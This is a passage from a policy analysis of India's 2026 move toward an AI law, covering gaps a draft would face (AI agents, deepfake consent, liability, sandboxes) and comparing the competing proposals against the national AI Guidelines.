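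Krishnan's other argument was that governments around the world now believed AI needed regulation. His main example was the American limits on frontier models. *India's AI Reckoning* (Tiwari, 2026) also attributes India's change of policy to those limits, and to troubling UN findings on safety standards. The limits may explain what Krishnan said in July, but they cannot explain Vaishnaw's interview, because Washington's order to Anthropic came a day after it. Regulation was not spreading everywhere, either, since the EU postponed its high-risk duties in the month Krishnan made this argument.

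The American limits also raised the problem of access for Indian officials. Telecom Live's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* describes their plans to reorganise the IndiaAI Mission around sovereignty, safety, talent and research, partly so that Indian users keep access to critical AI systems whatever happens abroad. A safety law would not solve the access problem, and spending is the more suitable response.

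The record is weakest on the evidence that the committee had hoped to get from a national database of AI incidents. EY's *AI governance guidelines* praises the idea because policy could then rest on "concrete experience rather than hypothetical fears". It is unclear whether anyone has begun to build the database, so the officials were relying on a few serious cases, warnings about cybersecurity and events abroad. That evidence is enough to justify a consultation, and probably some duties on the developers of powerful models, but it does not show that India needs general rules for every sector.

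### Questions a draft would have to settle

The government has named subjects for the law to cover but has published no provisions. A draft would have to address several gaps that the Guidelines committee or the courts have already found.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are the newest of these problems. The committee thought they might require India to "rethink our current approaches to governance", and recommended audit trails and human review at critical points. A law would have to define those points. Suppose a textile firm in Surat lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent pays a forged invoice for ₹400,000. Requiring a person to approve every payment would make the agent useless. Requiring approval only above ₹100,000 would have stopped this payment, but a fixed sum in a statute would soon be out of date, and a fraudster could stay below it by sending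 five invoices for ₹80,000 each.

Another gap is consent for the use of a person's face or voice. The February rules deal mainly with labels and unlawful content. If a coaching company in Kota clones a popular teacher's voice without her consent for an advertisement and labels it properly, the company may well comply with the rules. Courts can help her. In July the Madras High Court treated altering and sharing a woman's images as a violation of her constitutional right to privacy and dignity. But the teacher would have to bring a case, and India has no statute devoted to deepfakes. A general consent requirement would protect her better, but it would need exceptions for satire and news, or politicians could use it against their critics.

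Liability is harder to settle in a consultation, because the main question is who should bear a loss that nobody caused through carelessness. Graded liability does not resolve this. Parliament could make suppliers pay for defects regardless of fault, as the EU does for physical injury. It could also create an insurance fund or leave the loss with the victim.

Sandboxes need legislation to offer companies immunity from more than a regulator's own rules. The committee wanted companies in a sandbox to have "reasonable legal immunities", but only if they published what they tested, which safeguards they used and what risks they observed. The RBI can relax its own rules for a test, but MeitY cannot use a guideline to suspend a duty that Parliament has imposed or to take away someone's right to sue.

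Krishnan called it a challenge to write a law that keeps pace with the technology. The usual solution is to put the main duties in the act and let the government change technical details, such as a computing threshold, by rules. This has the same drawback that Pattanaik sees in India's existing AI rules, which a single ministry can issue or withdraw without a vote in Parliament. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold for powerful models, but the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. India could adopt a similar check. A good reason to do so is that in March 2024 the ministry reversed its position within two weeks on whether AI models needed permission.

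### Competing proposals for the law

Most published proposals would put stricter rules on a small number of sensitive uses. They differ more on whether this requires a separate statute and on whom the rules should bind.

Pattanaik, writing in September, makes the broadest case. He wants India to build on its digital public infrastructure, borrow the AI Act's risk-based structure and avoid Europe's mistakes in applying it. Most importantly, he wants the law to hold the state to the same standard as business. He begins with the Samagra Vedika case and complains that "almost all" of India's current rules target platforms and private companies. By that standard, a state that uses software to cancel ration cards would face the same kind of duties as a bank that uses software to refuse loans.

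Pattanaik's description of the data protection act as "up and running" is somewhat too generous, since most of its duties have not taken effect. The act also lets the central government exempt state bodies for reasons such as security and public order. If the AI law he proposes had the same exemption, it might not cover the police. The EU's AI Act excludes national security and defence too, but it binds welfare offices and, in most of their work, the police.

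The government's own plans strengthen his argument. Ministries sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI after the February summit, so the number of public systems is likely to grow quickly. In an October speech, Vaishnaw put the main responsibility on industry and announced that the government would choose a panel of approved AI firms, which alone could bid for departments' AI contracts. MeitY could require bias tests and a way to appeal as conditions for joining the panel, which would protect some citizens years before an act could. These conditions would not cover systems that a department builds itself.

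A narrower proposal in The Sunday Guardian would legally require providers of high-risk systems and large general-purpose models to assess risks and document the results before deployment, after significant updates and when someone reports a serious incident. The reasoning is that nobody can later work out where a harm came from if the company kept no records. This seems right, and the RBI's finding that few banks using AI keep audit logs supports it. The cost would depend on the meaning of "significant". A company that changes its model every month might have to write 12 assessments a year under a strict reading, but one or two under a loose one.

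Tiwari also recommends studying the EU's risk categories and South Korea's law, and stresses protecting workers. A focus on workers would fill a gap, since the labour ministry has no seat in the group that coordinates AI policy. For children, Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill that would require online platforms to design their services to anticipate and reduce risks. IAPP does not expect Parliament to take up the bill, but it is one possible model for addressing the psychological harm that Vaishnaw mentioned.

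The case for restraint comes partly from business advisers. EY, a consultancy, argues that voluntary codes and light rules help start-ups grow. It has clients who would have to comply with a new law, although it could also earn fees by helping them do so. Mohanty, more practically, argues that even voluntary frameworks have to be technically easy to implement because small firms have limited resources. This applies even more to compulsory duties. It is a good reason to exempt small firms from paperwork but a weaker one to exempt them from responsibility, since a hiring tool from a company with 12 employees can reject as many people as one from a multinational.

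*Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?*, an article on the legal news site Bar and Bench, opposes a "giant standalone AI law just yet". It proposes putting accountability rules into existing laws or the planned Digital India Act, and using sandboxes, tax breaks and public contracts to reward responsible companies. But it also calls for independent audits and human oversight of AI in policing, credit scoring and welfare. These demands are stricter than anything in the Guidelines, and for private lenders they go further than the EU's rules, which let most providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves.

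Pattanaik therefore disagrees with Bar and Bench mostly about which legal instrument to use. Amending existing laws could be quicker for banks, because the RBI can already give them orders. It would work badly for hiring and welfare, which have no comparable regulator, and the Digital India Act has been stalled for years. A short act could cover those two fields, bind public bodies and leave banking to the RBI.

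### Whether the change departs from the Guidelines

The decision to consider a law is consistent with the Guidelines. The committee rejected a separate law only "at this stage", based on its assessment of the risks in 2025. It also expected voluntary compliance to be a first step, after which "binding legal enforcement may be necessary".

The order of events fits the committee's plan less well. The committee had planned to review gaps in existing law, collect evidence of harm and amend current statutes before anyone drafted new ones. The government announced drafting after eight months, with the review only partly done and no known incident data. It did not claim that companies had ignored the voluntary measures, and it has published nothing that would let anyone check whether they had. The decision may still be right, because the committee's timetable assumed that risks would grow slowly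 enough for regulators to study them, and June's cybersecurity warnings gave the government a reason to doubt that.

The law's content will matter more than its timing. If it makes some voluntary measures compulsory and leaves enforcement to sector regulators, it will carry out the committee's plan early. Imposing duties on developers of frontier models, however the models are used, would depart from the committee's advice to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Krishnan's remarks in July pointed towards such duties, since he wanted safeguards that AI platforms themselves must follow. Vaishnaw's remarks in October were closer to the Guidelines, as they emphasised techno-legal tools and the industry's own responsibility.
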